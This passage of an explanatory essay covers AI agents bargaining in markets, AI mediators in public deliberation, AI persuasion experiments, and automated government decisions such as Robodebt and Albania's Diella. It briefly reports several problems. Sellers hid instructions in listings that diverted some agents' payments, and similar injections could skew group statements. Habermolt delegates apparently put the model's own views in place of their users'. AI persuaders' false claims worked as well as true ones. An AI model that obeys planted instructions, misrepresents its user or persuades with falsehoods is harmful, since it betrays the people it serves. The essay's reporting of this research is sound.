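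When the agents started with the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. With an ordinary search tool, they and the other leading models did worse, but still better than a shopper who picks the cheapest restaurant that serves the dish without checking for the seating and music. So asking another agent about details that a menu leaves out is valuable, as Krier would expect.

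The agents did worse when they had more choice. When Bansal and colleagues increased the number of search results from three to 100, customers' total gains fell by 4.3 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 and 65.4 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. (GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it may have been capable of more.) Most models contacted only a few of the businesses they found. Depending on the model and the type of business, they accepted the first offer they received 60 to 100 percent of the time and hardly ever chose the third, so a business would gain more from replying faster than from offering a better price.

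Some businesses in the simulation also cheated by putting fake awards, invented reviews, scare stories about competitors or hidden instructions to customers' agents in their descriptions. A customer's protection would depend on which agent she had, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these tricks, while GPT-4o and two smaller open-weight models were much easier to fool. Hidden instructions to choose the cheating business often diverted all their payments to it.

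All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well wait to compare offers before choosing. The simulation also didn't let agents learn from earlier purchases or let cheats improve their tricks. The most lasting lesson is probably about market design. If a marketplace held all offers for a minute and then showed them together, businesses would gain nothing by replying in the first second, even if agents still tended to choose too soon.

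### Real belongings and unequal agents

The customers in that study were imaginary, so nobody could be pleased or disappointed with a purchase. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) had real people trade their own belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees in San Francisco, for less than ten minutes each, about what they wanted to sell and buy and how they wanted to bargain. Each employee's agent got $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings, made offers and closed deals without consulting the employees again.

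Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's most capable model at the time. In the other two, each person had a 50 percent chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model. The employees exchanged real goods based only on one of the all-Opus runs, in which agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. The interviews had left gaps in what the agents knew, and one man's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. Still, 46 percent of the participants who answered said they would pay for such a service.

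People with weaker agents got worse terms. In the mixed runs, participants made about two more deals when Opus represented them than when Haiku did. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The average price was about $20, so each difference was 12 or 13 percent. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bicycle when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did. These price estimates are less certain than the difference in the number of deals, because agents chose whom to trade with and Opus may also have found better opportunities.

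Participants hardly seemed to notice the difference. They rated the fairness of Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 meant fair to both sides. Anthropic also showed participants their results from all four runs without saying which models had produced them. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result.

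This evidence is only suggestive. With 28 people, at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus before a standard statistical test could rule out chance, so the survey could easily have missed a moderate ability to tell the difference. People may also have cared more about which objects they got than about a few dollars. The real exchange used only Opus, so participants judged Haiku's deals on paper and nobody went home with a worse deal because of it. The market was also a friendly one, run by their employer.

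Even so, the result casts doubt on one of Krier's main safeguards, which is that he expects people to identify agents that serve them badly and switch to better ones. The owner of the bicycle can't see that another agent would have got $27 more, because in ordinary life each sale happens only once. A regulator or consumer group could compare agents as Anthropic did, by giving several of them the same goods and instructions, and publish the results.

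Better instructions might be a cheaper remedy than a better model, but the evidence is mixed. In Project Deal, Anthropic found that telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on its chance of selling, the price it got or the price it paid. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) reports on an MIT competition in which people wrote instructions for AI negotiators, and GPT-4.5 rated each set of instructions for warmth and dominance. Warmth was crucial to success. Dominance helped agents claim a larger share of the value in the deals they reached, but had no significant effect on other outcomes. The two results may be compatible, because Project Deal had too few participants to rule out a small benefit from toughness. In the office market, at least, having the better model mattered more than the instructions.

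### How sellers and platforms would respond

Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to reduce the profits companies make from customers' mistakes. For example, many people choose a phone contract that doesn't suit how they use their phone, and an agent could pick one that does. Agents can also bargain for longer than people because they cost little to run. In January 2026, an agent could start negotiating with dozens of owners at once for a holiday rental in the summer of 2027.

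But companies would adapt, perhaps by making prices harder to compare or writing product descriptions meant to sway agents. If an agent reveals how badly its owner wants something, a company can charge her more, so a good agent would need to keep some of her wishes secret while using them to find a match. Shahidi and colleagues recall that many economists expected the internet to eliminate price differences between sellers, which largely didn't happen. Their chapter offers arguments but no new data, and co-author Andrey Fradkin works for Amazon, which has a stake in how platforms treat outside agents.

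Much depends on who supplies the agent. Shahidi and colleagues contrast an agent that a customer uses at every shop with a "bowling-shoe" agent, which she borrows from the platform where she is buying. The borrowed agent takes little effort to use and may have better information about the platform's products. But it may also steer her towards whatever earns the platform most, and it won't show her that another site is cheaper. Platforms could block or slow down outside agents to keep customers using the platforms' agents. Krier's proposal relies on delegates that each serve only one person, so people would have to be able to use their own agents everywhere. Platforms may allow this only if the law requires it.

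Cheap agents also make it easy for one person to pose as many. If the factory paid each affected household $30, someone could invent 50 households and collect $1,500. Krier's coalitions and equal votes would be open to the same fraud. Shahidi and colleagues discuss digital identity schemes that could prevent it, including one that uses iris scans to check that each user is a unique human. Such schemes work only if nearly everyone joins, so even a market with no central planner might need a central register. Agents can also flood a market with offers and applications, and Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to respond by charging for submissions.

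They are more hopeful about markets that people find too laborious to run today. One such market would use deferred acceptance, a matching method that David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962. Each job seeker applies to her first choice. Employers provisionally keep the best applicants they have places for and reject the rest, who then apply to their next choices, and this continues until nobody has any applications left to make. No job seeker can do better by lying about her ranking, which is an advantage over markets where lying helps. She may have to rank thousands of jobs, but an agent could do this for her from a few paragraphs about what she wants. The method only decides who gets which job, though, so the 1,000 households couldn't use it to divide the cost of insulation.

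### Auctions with equal budgets

In most of these markets, people with more money can still outbid everyone else. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper mainly from Google DeepMind, proposes giving every user the same amount of a special currency that their agents could spend on shared resources, such as computing power, data access or priority for urgent tasks. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who used an imaginary auction to work out what an equal division of resources would be.

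Suppose two families each have 100 credits, and their agents bid for a week in a beach house and a week in a city flat. One family gets the beach house for 70 credits and keeps 30, and the other gets the flat for 40 and keeps 60. The result passes Dworkin's "envy test" if neither family would rather have the other's accommodation and leftover credits. Because the families started with equal budgets, neither could outbid the other by being richer, and the difference in what they got reflects what they wanted.

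The credits would have to stay separate from ordinary money to some extent. If the richer family could buy another 500 credits with dollars, the auction would become an ordinary market again. Tomašev and colleagues also want some separation because agents that negotiate at great speed could cause a sudden collapse like the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading contributed to a rapid fall in American share prices. A separate currency might keep such a collapse from spreading to the rest of the economy. But agents have to pay for things people use, so no useful agent market can be completely separate from that economy.

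Equal credits would also fail to account for differences in need. A family with an asthmatic child might have to spend half its credits on keeping trucks out of the street, while the family next door spent all of theirs on holidays. The first family would envy the second for having a healthy child, which no agent can bid for. Tomašev and colleagues point out that the auction leaves out people who have no agent or don't want one, and that others would need a separate way to consider their wishes.

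More capable agents could bid more cleverly with the same budget. A 2025 study by Zhu and colleagues found that stronger agents negotiated better deals for their users, and Project Deal later found the same when people traded their own belongings. Every participant in Project Deal started with $100, but those represented by Haiku, the weaker model, sold for less and paid more. An auction with equal budgets would therefore be fair only if people also had agents of similar quality, which would require supplying a good public agent or limiting the computing power each agent could use to bid.

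## AI mediators in public deliberation

Auctions and bargains take people's wishes as given, but in a debate about lowering the voting age, people may change their minds once they hear one another's reasons. Political theorists call this kind of discussion deliberation. Governments sometimes organise it as a citizens' assembly, in which a random sample of citizens discusses an issue, usually after hearing from experts, and makes recommendations. Assemblies are slow and expensive, and only a small group can hold a real discussion, so several research teams have tried giving part of the mediator's work to AI.

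The best-known AI mediator is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind named after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who proposed that people who reason together under ideal conditions will come to agree. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker et al., 2024) reports experiments that tested the machine with 5,734 people in the UK.

### How the Machine writes a group statement

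About five people each privately write a short paragraph on a question such as whether the voting age should be 16. A language model reads the paragraphs and drafts 16 statements that might express the group's common ground. A second model, trained on rankings by earlier participants, predicts how each member would rank the drafts. The Machine then combines the predicted rankings with the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares the drafts two at a time. Under this rule, drafts with nearly the same meaning don't split the vote.

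The Machine repeats the process, in effect an election among simulated voters, to produce a few winning statements, which the real participants then rank. They then criticise the group's favourite, again in private. The Machine uses the criticisms to draft revised statements, the participants rank those, and then they choose between the best original and the best revision. A question takes about 15 minutes, and the participants never talk to one another.

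### What the experiments found

To compare the Machine with people, Tessler and colleagues recruited 439 participants in 75 groups and made one member of each group the mediator. The mediators were trained and earned a bonus for each statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the Machine's statement to the human mediator's 56 percent of the time, a modest advantage over amateurs. Outside raters saw no difference in how fairly the two kinds of statement summarised the group's opinions. The Machine most clearly outperformed people on speed, taking seconds to write a statement when they took several minutes.

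Tessler and colleagues also measured agreement as the gap between the percentages on each side of a question. A group of five that splits three to two scores 20, and one that splits four to one scores 60. In three experiments with 1,692 people in total, the average score rose by about eight points. One person joining the majority adds 40 points, so the increase is roughly equal to one person doing so in every five groups. In the first experiment, the share of unanimous groups rose from 23 to 39 percent.

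Another 372 people read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator, and their agreement didn't change, so reading other people's views was not enough to increase it. But the AI may not have been essential, because groups also seemed to converge when they preferred the human mediator's statement.

People's views moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority, but minority opinions had at least proportional weight in the statements. Minorities made up 29 percent of the participants on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29 percent in the first statements and 36 percent in the revised ones.

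For a more realistic trial, the Sortition Foundation, which helps run citizens' assemblies, recruited a group of 200 people that matched the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, region and social class. They met online for an hour a week over three weeks in 2023 and discussed nine questions. Agreement rose by a similar amount. Support for reducing the number of people in prison went from 60 to 75 percent, and support for making asylum easier to get went from 39 to 51 percent, but views on Brexit didn't change.

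This virtual assembly had no experts and no fact-finding phase. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes that the Machine doesn't inform participants and only looks for common ground among people who are already informed. If all five members of a group share a false belief, the Machine can turn it into a well-written group statement.

### Three voters and three drafts

Even if the Machine wrote perfect drafts and predicted every ranking correctly, it would still need a rule for choosing the winning draft. Suppose three residents are discussing the street outside a school. Draft A would close it to cars all day, draft B only when school starts and ends, and draft C would leave it open and add a crossing.

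| Resident | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, who lives on the street | A | B | C |
| Ben, who drives to work along it | B | C | A |
| Carl, who has a shop there | C | A | B |

Carl would rather have a full closure than a partial one because it would at least bring in pedestrians, while changing hours would confuse his delivery drivers.

Ana and Carl prefer A to B, Ana and Ben prefer B to C, and Ben and Carl prefer C to A. Whichever draft wins, two of the three residents would have preferred the same alternative. If they vote on two drafts at a time, the order decides the result. C wins if they start with A against B, and A wins if they start with B against C. All three majorities are the same size, so the Schulze method produces a tie, which somebody has to break, perhaps by drawing lots.

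In a larger group, different rules can pick different winners from the same rankings. Suppose four people rank the drafts as Ana does, two as Ben does and three as Carl does. A then beats B by 7 to 2, B beats C by 6 to 3, and C beats A by 5 to 4. The Schulze method in effect ignores the narrowest of these majorities and chooses A. Instant-runoff voting eliminates B, which has the fewest first choices. B's two supporters then go to C, which beats A by 5 to 4.

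Better drafting sometimes avoids the problem, because the Machine might find a draft D that most people prefer to each of the others. But such a draft may not exist, and the drafts that are easiest to agree on tend to be vague. Everyone can support "the street should be safe for children", but that doesn't settle whether the council should close it. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) found a similar trade-off among ten ways of producing a group statement. AI judges rated one method as most representative of the participants and a different one as easiest to act on.

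The voting rule also determines how much a minority's views count. Suppose four people rate one statement 9 out of 10 and a fifth rates it 1, while all five rate another statement 6. The first has the higher average, at 7.4, but the second would win under a rule that protects the least satisfied person. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an advantage of the Machine's design that organisers can choose the voting rule openly and adjust it. That is true, but somebody still has to choose the rule, and participants can object only if they know what was chosen.

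For large groups, Tessler and colleagues suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 virtual tables of ten. The Machine would look for agreement at each table, then among the ten tables in each cluster, and then among the ten clusters. People could check the statement at every level, which they couldn't easily do if the Machine merged 1,000 opinions at once. But the layers could distort the result. If six votes out of ten were enough at each level, 216 well-placed residents (6 × 6 × 6) could determine the final statement for all 1,000.

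### Later projects and public reluctance

Researchers have since tried related tools on real disputes. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) describes peace dialogues between Israelis and Palestinians in which language models cut the time needed from months to hours. Between 84 and 96 percent of participants agreed with statements such as a call for an immediate ceasefire and the release of hostages. People who join a peace dialogue are probably more conciliatory than other Israelis and Palestinians, so these figures are weak evidence of what either public would accept.

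*Automatic generation of DRI Statements* (2025) tested software that writes the survey statements researchers use to measure how well people deliberate. The test used a 100-member citizens' assembly on health costs in Switzerland.

*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports on a study of 1,850 people in Germany, who were less willing to take part in deliberation if AI would facilitate it. People already sceptical of AI were especially reluctant. The respondents were reacting to the idea and hadn't seen what such a system produces, so experience might change their minds. But if sceptics stay away, an assembly with an AI mediator will not represent the public, even if the mediator treats everyone who attends fairly.

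### Is deliberation valuable for its result?

People who value deliberation mainly for its result want decisions that are well informed, fair and widely accepted. To them, it matters little whether a person or a machine writes the statement. Tessler and colleagues point out in their 2026 paper that a policy usually affects far more people than could meet in one room. Including more of them might therefore justify losing some of the trust and empathy that people develop face to face.

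Other people value deliberation because citizens do it themselves. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises several critics of the Habermas Machine who take roughly this view. Volpe argues that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's freedom to reason together, and that Habermas himself did not treat consensus as a goal to steer discussion towards. Palomo Hernández adds that the machine's training data, target and voting rule each contain an assumption about what deliberation is for. An essay in Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* likewise argues that AI should support the human and relational side of democracy.

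A practical argument also supports the critics' position. People who argue with their neighbours get practice in judging arguments, and a public without that practice would find it harder to notice when a mediator had gone wrong. Still, people who use the Machine have a good deal to do, since they write, read, criticise and rank. In two-thirds of the rounds, they said the final group statement expressed their view better than their own original paragraph.

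AI delegates would take over most of this work. A delegate that always ranked the drafts as its owner would could replace her without any loss if only the result matters, but it would deprive her of something if taking part matters too. Either way, people change their minds while they deliberate. A delegate that has only its owner's current views must predict what she would think after hearing everyone else, and the result will be wrong if the prediction is.

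Low and colleagues studied AI delegates on Habermolt, a public website where agents interview their users and then deliberate for them. By May 2026 the site had hosted 140 deliberations with 159 agents. An agent can join a discussion without asking its user, write an opinion from what it remembers about that user, propose a group statement, and rank the statements other agents propose.

Agents that acted alone wrote more similar opinions than agents that first interviewed their users about the topic. On a scale where 1 means identical, average similarity was 0.745 without interviews and 0.649 with them, although the figure for interviews is based on only 33 opinions. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Agents with longer records of their users' views did not write more distinctive opinions. Low and colleagues suspect that the language model's own views were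 replacing the users'.

Users can correct anything their agent writes, but only 8 of the 91 who had submitted an opinion through one of the site's own agents revised one. The others may have been satisfied, or they may never have looked. A correction changes only what the agent does in future, so the user has to find and fix its earlier mistakes herself, which becomes more work as the agent joins more discussions for her. So far, delegates do poorly even for people who care only about the result, because nobody can be sure whose opinions the site is combining.

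### AI against expert persuaders

An AI system that can find wording a whole group will accept might also be able to find wording that steers the group where someone wants it to go. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured how persuasive AI is when instructed to persuade. The UK AI Security Institute funded their four experiments, which covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

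In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy on a scale from 0 to 100. They then exchanged text messages for about 14 minutes with an AI system or a human persuader, without being told which, and rated the policy again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The AI persuaders shifted ratings by about 13 points relative to the control group.

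| Human persuaders | Points they moved people | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them spent another eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The coaching didn't significantly improve their results, and AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

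Much of AI's lead seems to come from how much it can write. It replied with 294 words on average in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied the coached debaters. The limit also cut its factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Conversations with more claims were more persuasive, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. Participants mostly couldn't tell which persuaders were making things up.

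In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, 5 to 10 months after the conversations about policy, and found that most of the persuasive effect had worn off. AI's effect on the people who answered had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. A single conversation is therefore unlikely to change a country's politics for long. But an assembly may vote the same afternoon, so a mediator that briefs the members beforehand would need to sway them only until the vote.

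The participants were paid volunteers chatting with strangers, and people might resist persuasion more in a dispute that affects their own street. The AI was also trying to persuade them, which the Habermas Machine is not designed to do. The experiments still give a reason to care about who controls a mediator. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the companies that build these systems could influence a debate by deciding which positions their models will argue for, even if everyone has equal access to the models.

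### Safeguards that researchers have tested

Criticism from participants improves the Machine's statements. People might prefer a revised statement just because they see it last, so Tessler and colleagues had another 245 participants compare revisions by two versions of the Machine, only one of which had received their criticisms. The participants ranked the revisions from the version that had received them higher. Tessler and colleagues also found no significant link between the direction the Machine's statements leaned and the direction groups moved. This is some evidence against accidental bias, but nobody had instructed the Machine to steer people, so the result doesn't show what would happen if someone did.

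Participants might also try to cheat, for example by hiding instructions to the model in their paragraphs, as dishonest businesses did in the simulated market. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* found that such text can skew a group statement and that a set of defences substantially reduced the effect. Exaggeration is harder to detect, because an extreme opinion may be sincere. Tessler and colleagues say in their 2026 paper that the Machine was built on the assumption that people are honest, and that researchers still need to study how participants could exploit it.

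Telling people they are dealing with AI probably isn't enough to limit its persuasive power. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Disclosure needn't remove the benefits either, since *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) reports that its bot brought in more arguments even when people knew it was AI. Limiting the AI to human speed reduced its persuasiveness much more, but the slower version was still as persuasive as a coached debating champion. Most organisers would want a neutral mediator to be less persuasive than that.

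Another approach is to give the AI a smaller job. Stanford's Online Deliberation Platform manages the speaker queue and the agenda and encourages quiet members to speak, but leaves the discussion itself to the participants. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) reports that more than 30,000 people used it between 2018 and 2025. In a Finnish trial, researchers randomly assigned people to meet in person with a human moderator, by video with a human moderator, or on the platform without one. Opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three groups, and an audio-only trial in Nepal had mostly consistent results.

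Software that manages speaking turns has fewer chances to steer a discussion than software that writes the conclusion. The platform still has some, because it privately suggests arguments that the group has neglected, and its designers decide how it identifies those arguments. Gelauff and colleagues also admit that they haven't been able to reproduce online the understanding that people develop over coffee and meals.

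Tessler and colleagues propose showing participants the rankings that the Machine predicts for them, so that they can correct its mistakes during the discussion. Experience with Habermolt suggests that many people wouldn't bother. It emails users each week about the action by their agent that seems most likely to misrepresent them, but they still rarely make corrections. Organisers could rely less on such corrections by giving the same paragraphs to mediators from two companies and asking participants to discuss any differences between the statements.

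## Government offices and tribunals that hand decisions to AI

Benefits offices and tribunals make binding decisions, whereas citizens' assemblies usually only make recommendations. Governments have automated such binding decisions for decades, mostly with simple rules rather than AI. One of the best-documented failures is Australia's Robodebt scheme, which shows how long it can take to stop an automated process even when people inside the government know it is unlawful.

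### Robodebt

Australians on unemployment benefit report their income every fortnight, and the benefit falls as their income rises. From 2015, the welfare department used software to compare these reports with yearly income in tax records. If the two didn't match and the recipient didn't explain why, the software divided the year's income by 26 and used the result as the recipient's income for every fortnight.

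Suppose a man earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, or A$26,000, and then loses his job. For the next 13 fortnights he truthfully reports no income and receives A$500 each time. The software spreads his wages over the whole year and treats him as having earned A$1,000 a fortnight while he was unemployed. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above A$100, the software calculates that he should have received only A$50 a fortnight. The department therefore bills him A$5,850 (13 × A$450), although he owes nothing.

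To clear their names, recipients had to find payslips that might be several years old. The department's staff used to ask employers for this information, which limited them to about 20,000 checks a year. Once recipients had to do the work, the department could start about 20,000 checks a week.

Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the law didn't allow debts based on averaged income. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, reached the same conclusion, but the department kept raising the debts and did not appeal. The national ombudsman criticised the scheme's letters and procedures that year without settling whether it was lawful. The government stopped relying on averaging alone only in November 2019, after Victoria Legal Aid had sued in the Federal Court and the government's Solicitor-General had advised that the practice was unlawful. Later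 that month the court declared, with the government's consent, that a debt raised against Deanna Amato was invalid.

By then the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. It refunded the money it had collected, paid A$112 million in compensation to settle a class action, and agreed in 2025 to pay another A$475 million. In 2023, a royal commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commission had heard from the mothers of two young men who killed themselves after the department pursued them for debts.

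Robodebt's software only did arithmetic, so the scheme doesn't show how well a modern AI system would judge a claim. A better system might have noticed that the man had lost his job halfway through the year, but it wouldn't have stopped officials from disregarding the legal advice they had. Appeals corrected individual debts, but the department could issue new ones much faster than a tribunal could hear cases.

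### Diella, Albania's AI minister

Edi Rama, the prime minister of Albania, promised to go much further than Australia had. In September 2025 he presented an AI system called Diella as a minister that would manage and award all tenders in which the government hires private companies. He said this would make Albania "a country where public tenders are 100% free of corruption" (Reuters, 2025). Diella had started that January as a chatbot that helped citizens use e-Albania, the government's online portal.

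Diella never legally became a minister. According to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025), the constitution requires every minister to be a natural person. The president's decree didn't list Diella among the ministers and made Rama responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister". Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to strike down this provision. The court rejected their request on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons a month later.

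The court rejected the complaint on largely procedural grounds. According to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026), the judges found that the decree addressed one person and laid down no general rule they could review, and that the members had no standing to bring the rest of the complaint. The court also described Diella as a platform for processing procurement data that has no legal personality and cannot act independently. Two judges dissented and would have annulled the provision, according to *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026).

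The court also set limits on any use of AI in public office. AI cannot create, extend, transfer or replace a power that the law gives to an official. The official who holds the power is always responsible for what happens through the system, as 24 Ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”* (2026) reports. There must also be a way to suspend the system if someone may have tampered with its data. So if Diella ever recommends a winner, a human official must sign the contract and answer for it. The court hasn't yet had to apply these limits to a tender, so it is unclear how much checking it expects from the person who signs.

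There may be no such tender yet. A year after the announcement, the head of Albania's procurement agency told Balkan investigative reporters that the project was still in development and that its staff had only just finished drafting the technical specifications. El País' *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*, which describes the interview, adds that Diella has no ministry building, staff or budget. Anila Bisha, the actor whose face and voice Diella's avatar uses, went to court because, according to DW, she had agreed only to a chatbot and nobody told her about the minister. The government denies misusing her likeness.

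In November 2026 Rama presented a new plan for centralised procurement. According to Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model*, AI would analyse risks and prepare documents, and Diella would keep a file on each business so that bidders no longer had to gather the same papers for every tender. This is a much smaller role than awarding every contract. Rama also announced a second AI system, Gjoni, and said that losing bidders would be able to check every page of the process by hand. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* quotes him admitting that this was "contrary to what was said at the beginning". The change matters because bidders need to know why they lost if they are to appeal, first to Albania's procurement commission and then to a court.

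Prosecutors have been investigating AKSHI, the state agency that developed and runs Diella. They have examined 19 of its tenders, worth up to about €59 million, and allege that a criminal group fixed the winners in advance and inflated the prices, according to Tirana Times' *Arrest Exposes Albania’s Crime-Politics Nexus* (2026). The allegations are unproven, and the suspect tenders did not include Diella's development.

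The alleged method shows what an AI minister could and couldn't prevent. Suppose three companies offer to supply servers for €4 million, €4.5 million and €6 million, but a corrupt official has written the tender to require a certificate that only the third company holds. An AI system that scores the bids impartially will exclude the two cheaper ones and award the contract for €6 million. It could do more good by comparing hundreds of past tenders and finding that officials required this certificate only when this company was bidding, but the warning would have to reach somebody outside the agency.

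The right to appeal needs protection too. According to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), prosecutors suspect that an entrepreneur was kidnapped and threatened with death in 2025 to make him withdraw appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. If that is true, an impartial scorer would not have solved his problem.

### Laws drafted with AI in the Emirates

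*AI in public Procurement* (Brojka, 2026) notes that Albania also uses AI to translate its laws and align them with European Union law. Lawyers can check that work against the European text. The United Arab Emirates wants AI to help with the more political task of proposing what the law should be.

In April 2025 the cabinet of the United Arab Emirates approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office, and the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, said AI would speed up lawmaking by up to 70 percent. The plan was to connect the country's laws with court rulings, government procedures and public services, so that AI could track a law's effects and suggest amendments. A government white paper of January 2026 calls the planned system a "digital twin" of the country's regulations. The system would also simulate how a change would affect the economy and society, according to WAM's *UAE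 Government launches at World Economic Forum in Davos its 1st Whitepaper* (2026). The cabinet's secretariat developed the paper with the consultancy PwC and the AI company Presight, which both stand to gain if governments buy such systems.

The government's ambitions have grown faster than the evidence that the system works. Mondaq's *The UAE Artificial Intelligence And Data Authority* reports that in April 2026 the cabinet set a target of moving half of federal government sectors, services and operations to AI agents within two years. But on 20 November 2026, 19 months after the first announcement, the cabinet's secretary-general still described the government as developing a legislative-intelligence system, according to Al Bayan's *مريم الحمادي* (2026). The 70 percent figure is therefore best read as a target.

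People formally keep the final say over laws in the UAE. The country's white paper makes AI an assistant and reserves final authority for human judgement, according to Nandkeolyar in *UAE introduces inaugural whitepaper on regulatory intelligence at Davos*. Under the constitution, ministers prepare a federal bill, an advisory council debates it, the rulers of the seven emirates approve it and the president signs it. Courts can refer a law to the Federal Supreme Court if they think it violates the constitution.

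It is harder for people to correct a law that is constitutional but bad for them. Suppose the simulation predicts that shorter notice periods for evictions would bring more flats onto the market. Even if the prediction is accurate, someone must still decide how much a family's security in its home should count against a larger supply of flats. Tenants can't vote out the rulers who decide this, and oil money already makes the government less dependent on its residents, about nine in ten of whom are foreigners.

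The effect of faster drafting depends on which steps AI shortens. Suppose a law now takes ten months and AI reduces that to three. Little is lost if lawyers spent the other seven months comparing statutes. But if tenants and businesses spent that time reading the draft and objecting to it, the government would lose one of its few ways of finding out that a law is harmful before it takes effect.

### An AI arbitrator for construction disputes

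The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a nonprofit that administers private dispute resolution, has built AI that drafts decisions. In arbitration, the parties agree to accept a private arbitrator's decision instead of going to court. Since November 2025 the AAA has offered an "AI arbitrator" for construction disputes decided from documents alone, without a hearing, if both sides agree to use it. The AAA developed it with QuantumBlack, the AI division of the consultancy McKinsey, using more than 1,500 earlier arbitration decisions on construction disputes.

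Suppose a building firm withholds $18,000 from a roofer because the roof was three weeks late, and the roofer blames the firm for delivering the beams late. Each side uploads the contract, invoices and messages to an AI arbitrator. The system summarises each side's claims, and the parties can correct the summary if it misstates them. It then analyses the evidence and drafts an award with reasons. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, changes whatever she thinks is wrong and signs it. Despite its name, the system is therefore only a tool, as long as she really reviews its work.

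The cost savings give the arbitrator a reason not to read all the evidence herself. If she charges $400 an hour and needs ten hours to study the file and write the award, her fee is $4,000, or 22 percent of the amount in dispute. With an AI draft she might need three hours, for a fee of $1,200, or 7 percent. Some of the saved hours would have gone into typing, but many would have gone into reading the evidence. Reading every message between the roofer and the firm would use up most of the saving, but if she skips some, she may miss the one that shows the beams were late.

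The arbitrator's review of the draft matters more than it would in a court, because an arbitration award is hard to appeal and any mistake she misses will usually be final. American courts can set an award aside for reasons such as fraud, bias or an arbitrator exceeding her powers, but usually not for errors of fact or law. The AAA offers an appeal to a second group of arbitrators, but only if both parties agree to it.

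When the AAA introduced the system, it announced plans to extend it to other kinds of dispute and larger claims in 2026. Outsiders can't easily judge the results, because arbitration is usually private. The most useful figure would be how often arbitrators change the drafts, especially how often they reverse the outcome. The AAA could also test for rubber-stamping by occasionally putting a deliberate mistake in a draft.

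Today the roofer can refuse the AI arbitrator if he would rather have a person read his file from the start. But if large builders write AI arbitration into their standard contracts, a roofer who needs the work will have consented to it before any dispute arises.

### How AI compares with human judges

Eric Posner and Shivam Saran, in *Silicon Formalism* (2026), compared GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, with 61 American federal judges. In an earlier experiment by Daniel Klerman and Holger Spamann, the judges had decided which state's law applied to a lawsuit about a car accident. Klerman and Spamann randomly varied the correct answer, whether the law was a firm rule or a looser standard, and which party was more sympathetic. Posner and Saran gave GPT-5 the same case.

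GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time, compared with 52 percent of the time for the judges. Neither favoured the more sympathetic party. Courts are supposed to treat like cases alike, and it is a serious failing when they don't. If each judge had a 52 percent chance of getting the answer right, two people who brought identical cases to different judges would get different answers about half the time (2 × 0.52 × 0.48 = 0.50).

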